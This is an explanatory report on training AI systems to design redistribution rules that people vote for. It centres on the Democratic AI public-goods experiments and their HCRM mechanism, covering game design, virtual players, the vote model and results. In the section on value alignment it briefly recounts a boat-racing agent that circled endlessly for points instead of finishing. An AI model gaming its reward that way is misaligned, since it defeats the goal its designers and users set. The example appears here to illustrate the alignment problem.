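# Using human preferences to align AI-designed policies and institutions

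## What problem is preference-trained policy design meant to solve?

AI systems can design rules for groups of people, such as a tax schedule or a way of sharing a common fund, and researchers can train these systems to produce rules that people vote for or choose. This approach combines mechanism design and value alignment. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead to a good result even when people pursue their own ends. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with what people want or value. The founding study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company DeepMind and three British universities. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money in an online game, with the goal of winning players' votes.

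### Four people and a common fund

In a public goods game, four players each start a round with some coins, which economists call an endowment. In one version, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 4 each. Each player decides in private how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund is then multiplied by 1.6, and someone must decide how to share it out.

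Sharing the fund equally gives every player a reason to hold back. Each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins, and a four-way split returns 0.4 of a coin to each player. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 of a coin, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. This is true whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about their own coins will free ride, contributing nothing and taking a share of what others put in. More generally, with a growth factor *r* and *k* players, a contributor gets back *r*/*k* coins for each coin contributed, so contributing makes the group richer but the contributor poorer whenever *r* is between 1 and *k*.

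If all four players start with 10 coins and contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one player keeps all 10 while the others contribute fully, the free rider ends with 22 and the others with 12. If everyone free rides, they all stay at 10. Koster and colleagues found that real players' contributions under an equal split fell over ten rounds, as in earlier experiments.

Unequal endowments can also make the richest player lose by taking part, even when nobody free rides. If four players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, contribute everything and split the return equally, each ends up with 8.8 coins.

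Other rules have their own drawbacks. Suppose the fund pays each player 1.6 times what that player put in. Free riding now makes no sense, and if everyone contributes fully, the four end with 16, 6.4, 6.4 and 6.4 coins. But the gap between the richest player and the rest has grown from 6 coins to 9.6. A rule that shifts a lot of money towards the poorer three would close the gap, but the richest player might then stop contributing, and the fund would lose its largest source. It is not obvious how whoever sets the rule should weigh these dangers against each other.

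### Mechanism design

Economists call the person or institution that sets such a rule the social planner, and the rule itself a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for the theory of mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account for the public, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), gives Hurwicz's definition. In a mechanism, participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. A message can be a bid, a vote or, in the case of the fund, a contribution. The planner must predict how people will respond to each possible rule and pick the one with the best predicted outcome.

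Designing policies and institutions is hard because people know things that the planner does not, above all what they want, and they may gain by misreporting it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that uses neural networks to design mechanisms, illustrates this with sealed bids. If the highest bidder wins and pays a price set beforehand, buyers exaggerate how much they want the item. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers understate it. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, buyers do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. A buyer who values a painting at 100 could lose 20 by bidding 130 and winning at a price of 120, or miss a gain of 20 by bidding 70 and losing to a bid of 80. A mechanism like this, in which people do best by reporting their preferences truthfully,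 is called incentive compatible.

Incentive compatibility can mean losing some gains from trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want to buy it. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by naming a price above her true value, and Peter by naming one below his. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika, so they miss smaller gains. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can capture all the gains from trade in such a case.

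Even with two people and one piano, the best available rule is a compromise, and the mathematics soon becomes very difficult. Tacchetti and colleagues note that economists have only partly solved the auction of two items to two bidders. They add that real people differ from the theory's rational agents. For instance, many people like equal shares even when contributions were unequal, and few reason many steps ahead about what others will do.

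In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. To find a rule for sharing the fund, the system tries one, players (real or simulated) respond, and the system adjusts the rule to increase the reward, which measures how well things went. Designers don't have to solve the equations or guess the form of the best rule in advance, but they do have to choose the reward.

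### Deciding what to aim at

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides value alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is getting a system to pursue the aim its designers have in mind. In one of his examples, researchers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, without ever finishing the race. The normative part is deciding what the aim should be. For the common fund, the normative question is what counts as a good way to share the money, and the technical question is whether a system trained on that standard will produce a rule that meets it when real people play.

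Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and add whatever values they like afterwards. A reinforcement learner maximises a total over time, which fits moral theories, such as utilitarianism, that also maximise something. It fits less well with the idea that people have rights that no gain to others can override.

The normative part is so difficult because people disagree. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion concerns one person and one AI agent, but a social planner must always decide for many people. In the game above, the player with 10 coins and the players with 4 have opposed interests, and they may also hold different and reasonable views of what is fair. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, argues that such differences would persist even if someone found the true moral theory,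 because evidence and argument would not persuade everyone. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful system would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it.

Gabriel therefore replaces the search for correct values with a search for a fair way to choose principles. He considers principles that many traditions already share, such as human rights, and principles that people would choose if they did not know their place in society. He also considers social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Voting belongs to this last approach, and Gabriel has reservations about it, partly because people's preferences can differ from their interests and values.

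More recently, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that dividing the problem into technical and normative parts leaves out too much. Labeling a question normative does not help anyone answer it. He would ask for whom a system is aligned, how closely, and who is made worse off, and he considers these governance questions that institutions must keep revisiting. The criticism seems especially apt for policy design, since a rule that divides money will nearly always suit some of the people under it better than others. However, the builder of a reinforcement learning system must still choose a reward.

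An earlier proposal, *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), argued that the public should help set the goals of AI systems that affect a whole society. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, an operator supervises a machine whose goal nobody disputes, as a pilot supervises an autopilot. Rahwan argued that systems with society-wide effects need more than an operator, because society must also settle how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and who should benefit and who should bear the burdens. With driverless cars, for example, people must decide how to divide gains in safety between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan summed up the idea as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. He and his coauthors had by then collected over 30 million decisions from the public about moral dilemmas for driverless cars, and he suggested social choice as one way to negotiate the trade-offs. His article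 offers a framework and an agenda but leaves open how to turn public judgements into a training goal.

### Three sources for the planner's objective

Researchers have taken that goal from a formula of their own, from weights they elicit from stakeholders, or from votes on the mechanism itself. The choice can greatly affect the outcome, as an invented example shows, again with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. A proportional rule pays each player 1.6 times their contribution and leaves the four with 16, 6.4, 6.4 and 6.4 coins. A levelling rule shifts some of the fund to the poorer players. The richest player responds by holding back 5 coins, and the four end with 11.2, 7, 7 and 7. The table scores both outcomes using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything.

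| Objective | Proportional rule | Levelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total coins | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Total coins × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Votes, if each player votes for more coins | 1 | 3 |

The simplest source of an objective is a formula. The AI Economist, a system that learned tax policies in a simulated economy, used the product of productivity and equality. Anyone can inspect a formula, and a computer can evaluate it without human input. But the first two rows of the table point to opposite rules, and nothing in the game determines which row is right, so the researcher who picks the formula has already decided much of the political question.

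Stakeholders can supply the weights instead. Suppose the planner's score is the total number of coins minus some weight times the gap between the richest player and the others. The proportional rule scores higher if the weight is below about 0.56, and the levelling rule scores higher if it is above. Researchers could ask the people affected how much the gap matters to them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe such projects for matching charitable donations to recipients and setting priorities for kidney transplants. These projects ask stakeholders which considerations matter, and may then combine the answers using a voting rule such as the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it. People must be able to state their priorities in the abstract, and their stated priorities may not match their behaviour.

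Voting on the mechanism avoids that demand. In the 2022 study, players spent ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for more pay. The vote was incentive compatible because the chance of returning to a mechanism equalled its share of the four votes. Each vote added 25 percentage points to that chance, so a player could only be worse off for choosing the mechanism they liked less.

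### The case for votes

Koster and colleagues argue that AI researchers should not have to choose the objective, because they may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. Deferring to experts would not settle the matter either, because economists and political scientists disagree about which mechanisms are fair or efficient. Societies already use majority voting to decide between conflicting views, and it allows the players' own standard of a good rule to shape the training, whether or not they could put it into words.

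Voting after experience also partly answers an old worry about public opinion. Rahwan cites the journalist Walter Lippmann, who held that lay people cannot know enough to judge every policy question. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value. Players who have lived under two rules for ten rounds can say which they prefer without knowing any economic theory. Giving people this kind of experience before they vote is feasible in a half-hour game but much harder for a pension system.

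Using votes spares researchers from choosing a formula, but they still choose who votes, what game the voters play, which rivals the new rule must face and how to count the result. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 study, acknowledge that researchers decide which groups to sample and how to aggregate their preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that human planners are likely to choose institutions that reflect their own interests, and there is no reason to exempt the people who build artificial planners. Koster and colleagues present their method as a research tool for finding promising mechanisms. They reject the idea of an "AI government" and leave it to elected people to adopt policies.

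### Five steps

Projects that train a planner on human preferences differ a good deal in detail, but most of the work falls into five steps:

1. Choose the people whose preferences will count. Koster and colleagues recruited players in the United Kingdom and the United States through crowdsourcing platforms.
2. Elicit their preferences, by votes, choices, rankings, ratings or statements.
3. Model the people, so that a computer can predict how they would act and what they would prefer under rules that nobody has tried yet. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people can supply: the 2022 system went through about ten million simulated games.
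4. Optimise the rule against the model, until further changes no longer raise the predicted votes or other score.
5. Test the rule on new people, preferably against strong rivals.

The last step matters because the model in step 3 is trained on data from people who played under older rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the field: researchers need a good model of people to find a good mechanism, but they cannot see how people behave under that mechanism until it is in place. One way out is to add the new players' behaviour to the data and retrain both the model and the rule.

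## How can an AI system learn a rule that people will vote for?

To train a system on votes, Koster and colleagues needed a game in which different rules lead to clearly different outcomes, a simulation of the people who play it, and a formula that predicts their votes. They built all three before training the network that designs the rule, and their choices at each stage limit which rules the network can find.

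### The game

In each of the game's ten rounds, player *i* contributes a whole number *c*ᵢ of their *e*ᵢ coins to the common fund, which is multiplied by *r* = 1.6. The mechanism then pays the player *y*ᵢ coins, so the player ends the round with *e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ. A mechanism must pay out the whole fund and cannot take coins that players kept, so the harshest penalty it can give a free rider is to pay them nothing.

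One player, the head player, always received 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, all received the same amount, which varied between groups from 2 to 10 coins. The researchers assigned these roles at random and told players that their endowments would not change during the session.

A session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and had 34 rounds. Groups first played ten tutorial rounds in which everyone received an equal share of the fund. Two mechanisms, presented to players as "referees", then ran ten rounds each. After the vote, the group played four more rounds under one of them. Players could see what everyone had contributed and received, but they had to work out the referees' rules from experience because nobody explained them. They earned up to £8, and the researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that a coin was worth more in groups with fewer coins.

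The screen showed an equal split as the "original" earnings, next to the earnings after the referee had acted. This could have made an equal split seem natural and any other rule seem like interference. As a partial check, the researchers ran extra sessions in which players also experienced a different rule before meeting the referees. They report almost identical results in the conditions they tried.

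### One round under three rules

The researchers began with three rules named after positions in political philosophy. In the formulas below, *C* is the sum of the four contributions, and the fund grows to *rC*.

- The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally: *y*ᵢ = *rC*/4.
- The libertarian rule gives each player their own contribution back with growth: *y*ᵢ = *rc*ᵢ.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to *ρ*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ, the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed: *y*ᵢ = *rC* × *ρ*ᵢ/*P*, where *P* is the sum of the four fractions.

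Under the liberal egalitarian rule, people are responsible for what they do but not for what they start with. A player who gives 4 coins out of 4 has made the same effort as one who gives 10 out of 10, and receives the same payout.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The head player contributes 5 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The contributions add up to 17 coins, which grow to 27.2.

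| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's coins at the end of the round | Head player's coins after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player's fraction is 0.5 and each tail player's is 1. The fractions add up to 3.5, so the head player receives one seventh of the fund, or about 3.9 coins. The head player's contribution of 5 coins grows to 8, and about 4.1 of those go to the tail players. The head player ends the round with 8.9 coins and each tail player with 7.8, whereas by giving nothing the head player would have kept 10 and a tail player only 4.

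In this case, the head player would not do better by contributing more, because contributing all 10 coins would leave them with 8.8. Suppose each tail player has *e* coins and contributes all of them. A head player who also contributes everything receives a quarter of the fund, which comes to 4 + 1.2*e* coins. This exceeds the 10 coins they would keep by contributing nothing only if *e* is greater than 5. Contributing part of the endowment is never better than both contributing everything and contributing nothing. The liberal egalitarian rule therefore gives the head player a reason to contribute only if the others have more than 5 coins each. If all four players have 10 coins, the rule is identical to the libertarian one, because equal fractions then mean equal numbers of coins.

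### How people responded

In Experiment 1, Koster and colleagues measured what 756 people contributed under each rule, with tail players receiving 2, 4 or 10 coins. Under the strict egalitarian rule, the head player's contributions fell in all three conditions and did not depend on how much the tail players had. This fits the incentives, since under an equal split contributing a coin costs the same however much the others have. Under the libertarian rule, the head player's contributions rose over time in all three conditions and were not reliably lower when the tail players were poorer (*p* = 0.069).

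Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions in those groups showed no reliable change over the ten rounds. Head players also contributed less when the others were worse off (*p* < 0.001), so the fund lost money in the groups where the tail players depended on it most.

The calculation above implies that when tail players had 2 or 4 coins, a head player who understood the rule and cared only about money would drift towards contributing nothing. These head players' contributions stayed flat instead. People may not have worked out the rule in ten rounds, or they may have been willing to give up some money for the group. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either one is a reason to base a simulation on what people do rather than on what would earn them the most.

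Some of the differences between rules in Experiment 1 could reflect practice. The strict egalitarian data came from the tutorial, which every group played first, and the researchers did not balance the order of the other two rules. However, they balanced the order of the rival mechanisms in Experiment 2 and found nearly the same pattern of contributions.

### A family of rules

The three rules belong to a larger family, which Koster and colleagues call the ideological manifold. Two numbers between 0 and 1 define each member. The number *w* sets how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution and how far on other people's. The number *v* sets how far contributions count as fractions of the endowment and how far they count in coins. The payout is a mixture of a relative part, *R*ᵢ, and an absolute part, *A*ᵢ:

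*y*ᵢ = *v* × *R*ᵢ + (1 − *v*) × *A*ᵢ

*A*ᵢ = *r* × [*w* × *c*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) × *c*₋ᵢ]

*R*ᵢ = *r* × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × *ρ*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) × *ρ*₋ᵢ]

Here *c*₋ᵢ is the average contribution of the other three players, and *ρ*₋ᵢ is the average of their fractions. The factor *C*/*P* converts fractions back into coins, so the payouts always add up to the fund.

Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = 0 leaves only *rc*ᵢ, the libertarian rule. Setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. The strict egalitarian rule comes from *w* = 1/4, because a quarter of a player's own contribution plus three quarters of the average of the other three is the average of all four. The same holds for the fractions, so *v* makes no difference here. If *w* and *v* are both 0, a player's payout depends only on what the others gave, and contributing brings the player no return.

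Other values give compromises. For example, with *w* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the head player in the round above would receive 5.9 coins and each tail player 7.1, halfway between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian payouts.

Researchers can compare many rules in this family by changing two numbers, *v* and *w*, but the family leaves out many others. For example, no choice of *v* and *w* produces a rule that pays nothing to anyone who gives less than some minimum fraction and pays generously to anyone who gives more. A neural network can represent such rules, so the researchers did not restrict the network to the family. They used the family to find a strong opponent for the network.

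### Virtual players

Training a designer takes millions of games, so the researchers built virtual players, which are neural networks that imitate how people play. Each is a recurrent network, which carries information from one round to the next and so can respond to the history of the game. In each round it receives 16 numbers: the endowment, latest contribution, contributed fraction and latest payout of each of the four players. These numbers pass through a layer of 64 units and then a memory layer of 16 units. The network outputs 11 probabilities, one for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The program rules out contributions larger than the player's endowment.

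The researchers trained these networks by imitation learning, comparing each prediction with what a real player did next. The training penalty was mainly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network had given to the player's actual choice. For example, if a player contributed 4 coins, the penalty was 0.69 if the network had given that choice a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it had given it 10%. The researchers adjusted each network's weights over 30,000 updates to reduce the average penalty.

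This method doesn't require a theory of what players want. If people contribute half their coins because half feels fair, the network can learn to predict that as readily as free riding. In the first round, for instance, most head players contributed none, half or all of their 10 coins. The simulation draws each contribution at random from the predicted probabilities, so two virtual players in the same position can act differently, as two people might.

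A model trained to imitate people is limited by the games in its training data. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, describes a training set of 4,809 ten-round blocks from pilot sessions. The set covered many endowments and mechanisms, but unevenly. It had 966 blocks with equal endowments and 1,271 with endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3, but only 326 with 10, 4, 4 and 4. It had none for two conditions in the final experiments, those with tail players on 6 and 8 coins. Those conditions did appear in games played by a separate group of 384 people, whose choices the researchers used to select the network's size and settings.

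Some pilot players also dropped out, and a program that contributed at random took their place. The researchers removed the program's choices from the data, but the remaining people had still been reacting to those choices. The published article describes these as a handful of games, but the preprint's counts imply that 2,318 of the 4,809 blocks, nearly half, had lost at least one player. People who see a partner contribute at random may well contribute differently themselves, though it is hard to say how much this affected the virtual players.

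### From payouts to votes

The networks predict contributions only. For votes, the researchers used a formula based on their pilot sessions, in which the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment. For each virtual player, the computer adds up *y*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ over the ten rounds under mechanism A, does the same for mechanism B, and takes the difference, *D*. The probability of a vote for A is a logistic function of this difference with a slope of 1.4:

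*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × *D*))

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as A becomes more generous than B, and falls towards 0% as A becomes less generous than B. The researchers chose the slope of 1.4 themselves but found that a wide range of values led to similar rules.

Dividing by the endowment makes a poorer player's vote much easier to win. Suppose two players are undecided, one with an endowment of 4 coins and the other with 10, and mechanism A pays each of them one more coin over the whole game. For the player with 4 coins, *D* rises by 0.25 and the probability of a vote for A goes from 50% to 58.7%. For the player with 10, *D* rises by only 0.1 and the probability goes to 53.5%. Near the point of indifference, an extra coin therefore raises the poorer player's probability of voting for A by two and a half times as much. There are also three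 tail players and only one head player, so maximising votes strongly favours the tail.

That reason weakens once a vote is nearly certain. If a tail player with 4 coins has received 12 more coins under A than under B, the modelled probability of a vote for A is 98.5%, and another coin adds less than half a percentage point. The same coin would raise an undecided head player's probability by 3.5 points. The formula therefore rewards a designer for giving money to undecided players in either group.

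The voting formula also leaves out the coins that a player keeps, because it counts only the payout from the fund. If the head player in the round above contributed nothing instead of 5 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule, they would end up with 10 coins rather than 8.9. But their payout would drop from 3.9 to zero, so the formula would score the round as worse. Likewise, a tail player who puts in 4 coins and gets 6.4 back has gained 2.4, but the formula counts all 6.4. Training on this formula therefore rewards the designer for drawing coins into the fund, even when this doesn't benefit the players.

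A later analysis of the votes in the main experiments gives the formula partial support. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint that payout relative to endowment was the only variable they tested that predicted votes against each of four rival mechanisms. But the payout in plain coins also predicted votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, and its statistical effect there was stronger. In those comparisons, people also favoured the AI-designed rule more than any of the measured variables could explain. A follow-up paper, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), replaced the fixed formula with a model that learned from data how the contributions and payouts in a game relate to the vote.

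### The network that designs the rule

The designer is another neural network. In each round it receives each player's endowment, contribution and contributed fraction, 12 numbers in total. It produces four scores, and a standard function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. Each player's payout is their share multiplied by the fund. In the worked round, the liberal egalitarian rule corresponds to shares of 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, but the network can output any other division.

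The researchers restricted the network in two ways. First, it treats the four positions alike. If two players swap endowments and contributions, their shares swap too, so the network cannot learn to favour a player because of their position. Second, it has no memory. It receives only the current round as input, so it cannot reward someone for earlier generosity or hold back money from a repeated free rider. These restrictions make the network less powerful, but it produces a single fixed rule that people can plot and describe. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, later gave memory to an AI designer for a game in which the size of the pool depends on earlier rounds. They trained it to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes.

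### Choosing an opponent

A vote is a choice between two mechanisms, so the designer needs an opposing mechanism. To choose one, the researchers held a tournament among members of the two-parameter family, in which virtual players contributed and the logistic formula determined the votes. The liberal egalitarian rule won. In the preprint's results for nine rules, it received about 65% of the votes against rules with *w* = 0, 53.3% against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against the halfway compromise described earlier. The researchers found no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the tournament had a clear winner.

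The narrow win over the libertarian rule shows why the virtual players are needed. A calculation that held contributions fixed would have badly overestimated the liberal egalitarian rule's appeal. If the worked round repeated ten times, each tail player would be about 99% likely to prefer that rule under the voting formula, and it would win nearly three of the four votes. Its actual share in the tournament was much lower, probably in large part because head players contribute less under it, which leaves less to share.

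A strong opponent also gives the network more to learn from, because many virtual votes remain uncertain. If the opponent were weak, most votes would soon be close to certain, and small improvements to the rule would hardly change them. The drawback is that the network learns to beat one particular rule, which the researchers picked from a family they had defined. Balaguer and colleagues later trained a designer without a chosen opponent.

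### Training on votes

Each training update began with two sets of 512 simulated games. The designer network divided the fund in one set, and the liberal egalitarian rule divided it in the other. The games covered eight levels of tail endowment, from 2 to 10 coins, so that the network would not become too specialised in a few conditions. The computer then paired the games and calculated how likely each of the four virtual players was to vote for the designer's rule, giving 2,048 modelled votes. The objective, *J*, was the sum of the four probabilities in a group, averaged over all the pairs. The network therefore learned to maximise the expected number of votes out of four, which is not quite the same as maximising the chance of winning a majority.

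To improve the rule, the computer has to estimate how a small change in the network's weights would affect *J*. Part of the effect is direct, because changing the shares changes the payouts, which changes the vote probabilities. These steps are smooth, so ordinary calculus can be used to calculate this part. The rest of the effect comes through the players' behaviour, because payouts in one round influence contributions in later rounds, which change the size of the fund. This part is harder to estimate because contributions are whole numbers drawn at random, so they do not change smoothly.

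The researchers dealt with this by working out the changes from a substitute formula:

*S* = *J* + ⊥(*J*) × Σ log *p*(⊥(*c*ᵢ))

The symbol ⊥ marks quantities that the computer treats as constants when it calculates the effect of a change. The first term captures the direct effect. The second term captures the effect through behaviour by adding up the log probabilities of all the players' contributions from round 2 to round 10. If a simulated game went well for the designer, this term pushes the weights towards payouts that make the contributions in that game more likely. The sum leaves out round 1 because players make their first contribution before the rule has paid them anything. In practice the researchers also subtracted the average from *J*, so that games with fewer votes than average push the weights in the opposite direction.

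The two effects often conflict, because paying the tail players more can discourage the head player from contributing. The voting formula gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. Suppose everyone is close to indifferent, and the designer moves one coin from a tail player with an endowment of 4 to the head player. This directly lowers the chance of winning the tail player's vote by about 8.7 percentage points and raises the chance of winning the head player's by 3.5, a net loss of 5.2. To make up for it, the fund must yield another 0.6 of a coin for the tail players. Since contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, the head player would have to contribute about 0.4 of a coin more over the rest of the game. The payment wins votes overall only if it encourages the head player to give more than that. The network never makes this calculation explicitly, but its training favours payments that win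 votes overall and removes those that lose them.

During training, the virtual players' weights stay fixed. The players have memory, so they can respond to a rule within a game, but they don't develop new habits from one game to the next. This avoids a problem that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, in which a planner and its players learn at similar speeds and the planner keeps adapting to behaviour that has already changed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the payouts in training fell outside the human data, so the virtual players had to generalise.

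After 10,000 updates, the researchers froze the network. They had gone through the cycle more than once, and the pilot data included games people had played under earlier versions of the rule. They named the final version the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

In the preprint's simulations, virtual players gave HCRM between 60.5% and 67.5% of their votes against the strict egalitarian rule, depending on the endowments, and between 52.1% and 60.6% against the libertarian rule. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, its opponent throughout training, the predicted share was only 51.0% to 51.9%. Real players later gave HCRM an overall majority against all three rules.

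## Did people prefer the rule the system designed?

In Experiment 2, Koster and colleagues asked new players to choose between HCRM and each of the three rules named after political philosophies. Each group played under HCRM and one of the other rules, with the order balanced across groups. Tail players had endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. After the tutorial, players learned that they would later have to choose between the two rules, so they had a reason to notice how each one affected them.

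In head-to-head votes, HCRM received 66.2% against the strict egalitarian rule (513 of 776), 60.8% against the libertarian rule (450 of 740) and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule (951 of 1,744). The researchers set a larger sample of players in advance for the last comparison because the simulations had predicted a close result.

The article reports 2,508 players but 3,260 votes. The player count seems to leave out the strict egalitarian comparison, since the counts for the other two comparisons in Koster and colleagues' preprint add up to 2,508.

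The four votes in a group are not independent, because the players have played the same game together. If the head player stops contributing, everyone has less to share. Koster and colleagues therefore used a test that keeps each group's votes together. They randomly swapped the labels on the votes 10,000 times and counted how often this produced a lead as large as the real one. For all three rivals, it happened less than once in a thousand times.

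These tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a preference for HCRM but not one against it. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the *p* values, and all three results would still be very unlikely if people had no preference. The choice of test matters more in the conditions where HCRM did badly.

### Results by endowment

HCRM beat the strict egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, with 56.8% to 70.7% of the votes, according to the vote counts in Koster and colleagues' preprint. The article gives the range as 56.0% to 67.0%, which does not match these counts, although the counts add up to the article's total of 513 votes out of 776. The table shows HCRM's share against the other two rules, calculated from the same counts.

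| Endowments | HCRM's share against libertarian | HCRM's share against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 59.9% | 64.5% |

In the published article, Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions and find no reliable difference between HCRM, which won 47.4% of the votes, and the liberal egalitarian rule (*p* = 0.897). This is fair for the combined figure, but the results differed between the two conditions. When tail players had 2 coins, HCRM lost by 162 votes to 210. A two-tailed test on those counts would give a *p* value of about 0.01 if every vote were independent. The votes are not independent and this is one of five conditions, so the result only suggests that players in this condition preferred the liberal egalitarian rule.

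HCRM's overall win over the liberal egalitarian rule also depends heavily on the groups in which everyone had 10 coins. When players started with unequal amounts, the liberal egalitarian rule, a one-line formula from political philosophy, was about as popular as the trained network. HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes in those groups, or 50.9%, by the preprint's counts. (These counts include 24 more votes than the published total, which would lower HCRM's overall share from 54.5% to 53.8%.) HCRM did well when tail players had 6 coins, but its loss at 2 coins cancelled out much of that lead.

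With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, so the bottom row of the table compares the same two rules twice, with different players. HCRM won with 59.9% and 64.5% of the vote. These results are the best evidence in the experiment that the network found a better rule than its strongest rival.

### What the system learned

Because the designer network has no memory, the researchers could map its behaviour by plotting the share of the fund that goes to the head player for each combination of head and tail contributions. The plots show a broadly liberal egalitarian rule, which pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that HCRM returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment.

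A mechanism must pay out the whole fund, so HCRM cannot withhold money from everyone at once. If all four players have 10 coins and each contributes 1, each gets a quarter of the fund because the network treats the four positions equally. The penalty affects players who give little while others give more, and the money they lose goes to the others.

HCRM has no simple formula, but an invented rule can show how this kind of penalty changes incentives. Suppose each player's share of the fund is proportional to the square of the fraction of their coins they contributed. Four players have 10 coins each, and three of them contribute 5 each. The table shows what the fourth player would receive from the fund.

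| Fourth player's contribution | Payout under the libertarian rule | Payout under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

Under the libertarian rule, raising the contribution from 5 coins to 6 brings in another 1.6 coins. Under the invented rule it brings in another 2.9. Some of that comes from the other three players, who can win it back by contributing more themselves. Koster and colleagues similarly say that HCRM gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more.

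If everyone ends up contributing everything, this competition makes nobody richer than the libertarian rule would, because all four players finish the round with 16 coins under either rule. The benefit must come earlier, while people are still learning how the referee behaves. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that HCRM overpaid generous players so that they would learn the best strategy faster. If they are right, HCRM's advantage among equals should shrink in longer games, because players under the libertarian rule would have time to catch up.

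The incentives are less favourable when endowments are unequal. In the earlier case, the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, the tail players contribute everything and the head player contributes 5. The liberal egalitarian rule gave the head player no reason to contribute more. Under the invented rule, the head player ends up with 7.1 coins after contributing 5 and 8.8 after contributing everything, so someone who wants to take part but is giving half has a good reason to give more. A head player who cares only about money would still do best by contributing nothing and keeping all 10 coins. HCRM can also take endowments into account directly, so its payouts will differ from these, but a steeper rule like this seems more likely to work on people who are already somewhat willing to contribute.

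### Why it was popular

To compare the rules, Koster and colleagues calculated the surplus and the Gini coefficient for each game. The surplus was the total coins players ended up with divided by the total they had received as endowments, and the Gini coefficient measured inequality in the players' final amounts. Endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 have a coefficient of 0.38, which the researchers compare to inequality in Russia. They report that HCRM achieved a favourable trade-off between high surplus and low inequality.

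The two egalitarian rules give a much richer head player little reason to contribute, and the libertarian rule widens the gap between that player and the rest. HCRM narrows the gap by taking money from the head player, but its penalty for low contributions pushes everyone to keep contributing. In Experiment 3, a rival AI-designed rule that paid mainly the tail players lost the vote after head players stopped contributing, which showed that favouring the majority is not enough to win its votes.

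The players' answers fit this explanation. After voting, they answered seven questions comparing the referees, such as which was fairer or better at encouraging collaboration. Koster and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a player's vote, by a wide margin, was which referee they thought would leave them personally better off. Opinions about fairness, collaboration and whether everyone would do better also predicted votes, but opinions about leniency did not.

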